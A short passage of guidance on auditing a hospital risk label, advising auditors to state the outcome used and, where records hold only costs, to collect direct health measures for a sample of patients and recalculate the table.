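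Auditors should also state which outcome they used, how the hospital recorded it and who was tested for it. If the label is meant to identify illness but the records contain only costs, the hospital should collect a direct measure of health for at least a sample of patients, including some with the low-risk label, and recalculate the table.
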